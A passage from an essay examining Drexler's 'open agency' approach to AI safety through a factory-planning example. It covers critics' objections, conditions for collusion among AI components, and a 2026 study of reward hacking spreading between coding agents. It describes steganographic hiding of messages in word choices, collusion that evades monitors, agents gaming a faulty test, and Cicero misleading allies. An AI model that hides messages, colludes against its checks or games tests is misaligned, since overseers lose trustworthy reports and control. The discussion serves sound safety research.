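If all five hold, a harmful proposal has to get past rival models, critics, managers and monitors to do damage, so the whole system can be much safer than its components. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 of his articles, Drexler argues that trustworthiness comes from the structure of tasks and governance, so not every component has to be reliable.

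The parts of Drexler's open agency need not be weak, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A model that could run the whole project can still be given the job of criticising one plan, just as a surgeon can spend a day reviewing other surgeons' work without forgetting how to operate. If the design depended on weak parts, it would stop working as models improved. Drexler expects it to get better, since the critics and monitors would improve too. Some other designs do require weak parts, such as the systems described on the website Keep The Future Human, in which no opaque component comes close to general human-level ability but the composite does.

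### Building a factory

Drexler names building a factory as a task that suits an open agency. Suppose a company wants one that makes 200,000 heat pumps a year and costs at most €400 million. It might proceed as follows:

1. Eight models from different developers each write five plans, covering the site, the machinery and the schedule.
2. Other models look for faults. One notices that a plan puts the warehouse on a flood plain.
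3. The company's managers read the best plans with the critics' comments and choose one.
4. They divide the work into limited tasks. One agent gets €30,000 and two weeks to find and test compressors. Another designs the ventilation but can't order anything.
5. Monitoring models compare spending and progress with the plan and report to the managers, who revise it.

Suppose one of the planning models favours factories that an AI could operate remotely. This preference might never be visible inside a single agent, but in the agency it has to appear in a plan, perhaps as a €2 million remote link that seven rival models left out of their plans. A critic assigned to find waste would probably question it.

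The managers' choice controls less of the result than it seems to. Choosing one of 40 plans supplies at most about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) of information about what they want, while a plan contains many thousands of bits, so most of the details come from the models. If the managers compared the 40 plans in 20 pairs, and the models revised their proposals after each comparison, the choices would supply up to 20 bits. Written comments would supply far more. An agency that revises its plans, as Drexler recommends, therefore gives people much more influence than one that only generates plans and discards most of them.

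### One part may hold the whole problem

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues with an imaginary Drexler, whom he distinguishes from the real one. Soares expects that if developers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain "a whole alignment problem". Richard Ngo had similarly argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

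In the factory, this applies most clearly to the planning models. A model that designs better factories than human engineers has to understand machinery, suppliers and regulations, and it may also understand the managers who will judge its plans. Confining it to planning doesn't remove any bad aims it may have.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the most dangerous and difficult kinds of misalignment are most likely to arise inside opaque components, not in the software that people write around them. This is a good reason to study the components closely, but the surrounding software still matters because it determines what a misaligned component can reach. For example, a planning model is more dangerous if it has access to the company's bank account.

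Drexler's position avoids the first half of Soares's dilemma because it sets no limit on how capable the parts can be. On the second half, he accepts that a part may be misaligned but argues that the others can contain it, so the disagreement is about whether they can. A critic much weaker than the planner might miss a well-hidden flaw, and an equally capable critic might share the planner's aims. The design needs capable critics whose faults differ from the planner's, which makes it depend heavily on the fifth premise. Drexler himself says in his 2019 report that the services approach would mitigate the problem of controlling powerful agents but not solve it.

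Soares also expects that someone else's undivided system would become more capable and cause a catastrophe before people with divided systems could prevent it. Structuring a system well can't answer this objection. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler agrees that well-behaved systems aren't enough, because other people may build dangerous ones, and argues that the world will also need strong defences.

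### What a limited task limits

An agent whose only goal is to find a good compressor within two weeks has no use for power over the company. Drexler adds that optimising for a limited task favours using fewer resources. In his later synthesis, he argues that evolution made self-preservation fundamental to every animal, whereas developers train models to perform tasks, and the model's survival isn't part of the objective.

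A model given a limited task may still have broader aims, because its dispositions come from its training. Ngo points out that developers may create general ability by training agents to interact with few constraints in simulated worlds, and that using such an agent as a service wouldn't make it limited in the way Drexler predicts. Drexler accepts that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to mislead its developers, remains a real risk. He considers it a problem for engineering and governance, not an inevitable result of high ability.

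The limits are still useful even if the model has bad aims. An agent with a €30,000 budget can't buy a €2 million remote link. Developers could also give a single agent a budget, but dividing the work lets them set a separate limit for each step.

These limits can fail when the same model does many of the tasks. Suppose the company gives 500 purchasing tasks, each with a €30,000 budget, to copies of one model that slightly favours a particular supplier. Every copy stays within its budget, but together they control €15 million. To catch the bias, a monitor would have to compare the purchases with one another as well as check each against its limit.

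### Readable plans and unstated reasons

A plan in an open agency has to be clear enough for another component to carry out. Drexler notes that people may be able to read it too, with some caveats, and that they can reject a plan if its explanation is poor. However, an instruction can be clear even when the real reason for it is left out. For example, a builder can install a controller from a particular company without knowing why the planner chose it.

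Carlsmith compares an open agency to a corporation whose staff write memos about their plans. Outsiders can understand such a corporation much better than an individual brain, especially if the memos faithfully describe what drives its decisions. He considers open agency one of three broad routes to transparency, along with making the models themselves more readable and eventually replacing machine learning with something easier to understand. The most prominent current version of open agency relies on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. But Carlsmith warns that this reasoning is already often unfaithful, and that very capable systems may have to think in concepts people can't follow.

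People can test some of the reasons a planner gives. If it says it chose a site because transport is cheap there, they can swap the transport costs of two sites and ask again. If the choice doesn't change, transport probably wasn't the deciding reason. This wouldn't work as well if the planner has carefully disguised its reason, because it might change its answer to fit the reason it gave.

Models could also hide messages to one another in readable text. If a plan has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, its wording could carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged messages. Carlsmith suggests paraphrasing. Having another model reword the plan would scramble this code, but not one based on the plan's contents, such as a choice between two equally good sizes of bolt.

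The managers can often reject a harmful plan without knowing the reason behind it. For example, they can see that the remote link is unnecessary and remove it. A plan is harder to judge when each step looks sensible separately but the steps do harm together, because the reason behind the plan would have been the best clue to how the steps combine.

### Whether the parts would cooperate against people

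Critics have long objected that very capable systems would collude against the people who set them to check one another. If every system could gain by cooperating, even a clever arrangement of roles might not stop them. Drexler answered this objection in a section of his 2019 report that lists conditions affecting whether collusion succeeds. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints that section.

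| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| The deception works even if some refuse to join | One refusal can expose it |
| They have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposing objectives |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few fixed channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes a single decision that the others can hardly observe |
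| They all know these circumstances | They don't share this knowledge |

Drexler points out that developers often have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. For example, different models produce different ideas, and a system with fewer connections is easier to manage.

Adding critics helps most when they decide independently whether to report a danger. If each critic has an 80% chance of staying silent about a danger hidden in a plan, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 11% with ten independent critics (0.8¹⁰) and about 1% with 20. But if the critics are copies of one model with the same prompt, they may all make the same decision, and the chance could stay near 80% however many there are. The managers also have to recognise a true warning, which gets harder if the other critics raise many false ones.

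Critics can be independent without being honest by nature, because a critic that gains by exposing faults may report a planner it would otherwise have helped. Drexler's critics would also use fixed models and have no memory of earlier cases, so they couldn't build trust or punish one another for speaking up.

Systems might still coordinate without communicating if, as Carlsmith describes, each worked out how the others were likely to reason. This would be easiest for copies of the same model, but a highly capable system might also predict different ones. Drexler calls it ill-founded to argue that such systems will inevitably collude. That seems right, since the conditions in his table would affect most attempts. But his own claim that people can "readily" avoid collusion is hard to accept too, for systems far more capable than any yet tested.

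### Vaid's experiments

Components can also fail together without planning to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied how AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The paper reports 17 experiments, each with a design fixed in advance, using six commercial models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent, or each round in the longer experiments. Most of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

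Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests accepted only a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that test alone.

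In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs. A program that passed the tests usually appeared there as "accepted".

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
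| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. A badly worded rule sent to every component can therefore make many of them fail in the same way, even if they never communicate.

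The last two rows of the table come from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled programs, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The comparison between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of a single neighbour, because agents working on a problem that was easy to cheat on would be more likely both to cheat and to have cheating neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw are better evidence of copying. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

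These results don't refute Drexler, because most of the teams didn't meet his conditions. Their agents ran on the same model, did the same job and read one another's work. The agents didn't have to conspire, because they could see a program that passed in the record, and the label suggested that passing this way was allowed. But many real teams also share a model and a record, so their builders shouldn't treat the agents' opinions as independent.

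One experiment did separate the roles, and it partly supports Drexler. An AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the workers. Giving a model a different job can evidently change its behaviour a great deal. But the reviewer's rejections didn't stop all the workers from cheating, and 59 of the 172 that saw the reviewed cheat went on to cheat themselves.

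The reviewer's job was also easier than judging a factory plan, because the reviewer had a written rule and only a short program to read. Vaid didn't test whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing others approve cheats, and the workers had no reason to deceive the reviewer. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a skilled planner trying to get a harmful plan past its critics.

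Several other results suggest how to build a better agency:

- **Memory:** After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This fits Drexler's advice to use components that don't remember earlier cases.
- **Warnings:** If an honest agent warned the team about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. If the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% did so despite the same warning. Critics should therefore have their say before the agency accepts a plan.
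- **Different models:** Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Adding a different model could therefore break a chain of copying. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a builder can't assume which model will resist.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar spread outside a controlled experiment. Agents in a swarm used exploits that other agents had suggested, apparently through a message board. It isn't clear how strongly the agents influenced one another, because an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

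### The price of dividing the work

Drexler accepts that a single agent can be efficient and harmless in narrow, fast tasks such as driving or playing a board game. He argues that large projects already need separate planning, work and auditing, so combining them in one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and only seem simpler.

Ngo replies that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also expects systems that learn their own internal connections to beat systems whose connections people designed, because people don't know the best way to organise thought. The learned vector in Figure's Helix robot is a small example of such a learned connection. Divided systems had mixed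 results in the Conductor and agent-team studies, which suggests that whether dividing the work helps depends on the task.

Checking also costs money. In the discussion of Drexler's essay, one supporter guessed that an open agency would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run as a single agent. For the factory, this might be worth it. If a single agent could plan the project with €100,000 of computing, 20 times as much would be €2 million, or 0.5% of the budget, and choosing the wrong site could easily cost more. But a company that answers millions of routine questions a day would probably not pay 20 times as much for each answer.

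Another commenter doubted that open agencies could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI. Managers can take a week to choose a factory site, but defenders may have only seconds to stop a cyberattack. Open agencies could approve some defensive actions in advance, though this would leave less room for human judgement during the attack.

Carlsmith's two main concerns about open agency are whether it can work at high levels of ability and whether it can compete. His best guess is that it will eventually carry a significant "tax", which will grow as developers make more of the important thinking readable. He still thinks the tax may sometimes be worth accepting, because some customers will want systems they can understand and steer, and even occasional access to expensive but trustworthy AI work could help with alignment research. This case is more modest than Drexler's and easier to accept, because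 it doesn't require open agencies to outcompete other systems everywhere.

### Aims that nobody gave to any part

Drexler's 2019 report argues that even a system of perfectly rational agents need not act as though it were maximising anything. For example, if three planning models each rank three factory sites and the agency decides by majority vote, the majority can prefer the first site to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, even though each model's own ranking is consistent.

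| Model | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three models prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Although each model has a consistent aim, no set of scores for the sites could produce these majority votes, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

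A composite can still push steadily in a direction nobody chose. Drexler's report calls such tendencies tropisms, by analogy with a plant that grows towards light, and distinguishes them from an agent's will. Suppose 10% of the factory's agents ask for slightly larger budgets than they need. With the extra money, they finish on time in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for the others. After each round, a program reuses the prompts of agents that finished on time. The odds that an agent asks for too much rise by half every round, because 90% is one and a half times 60%. After ten rounds, 86% of the agents do it. The agency now behaves as though it wanted a larger budget, although neither the agents nor the program had that aim.

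It makes sense to call this an aim if the agency keeps getting the same result after people block the first way of getting it. Suppose the managers forbid inflated requests. Some agents might instead exaggerate how hard their tasks are, get more money and finish on time, and the program would then spread their prompts. The managers would be struggling against something that works like a goal but isn't written in any prompt. Cicero is a milder, real example. Its parts together led allies to expect support that never came, although its builders had not given any of them the aim of deceiving people.

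Such a composite might also be hard to redirect. Drexler argues that generative planners treat goals as prompts, so people can change the goal by changing the prompt. Companies and governments also consist of people who can accept new instructions, but their goals are hard to change. An agency could have the same trouble for reasons that have less to do with people. If the managers decide to make batteries instead of heat pumps, the planner may switch at once, while the monitors still measure heat pumps and the stored notes still contain recommendations for the old suppliers. Drexler's advice to include plans for revising the plan helps only if the revision also covers the monitors and notes.

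A composite can also acquire a goal from the component that coordinates the others. Ngo argues that a coordinator able to combine services for almost any task would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the services to pursue them, even if each service was harmless. An orchestrator that remembers past projects, sets the other agents' budgets and decides what to do next is much closer to this kind of coordinator than one that plans five steps and then stops.

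People might also deliberately give an AI the overall goal to pursue. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company has little reason to keep paying her, so it removes her and tells the system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous. Drexler argues in his report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, but a company whose rivals had already done so might see more reason to follow.

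The 2019 report says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need further study. Unlike people trying to reform a corporation, the builders of an agency made of frozen models and ordinary code can copy it, run the copy in a simulated market, give it a new goal and check whether its spending changes to match.
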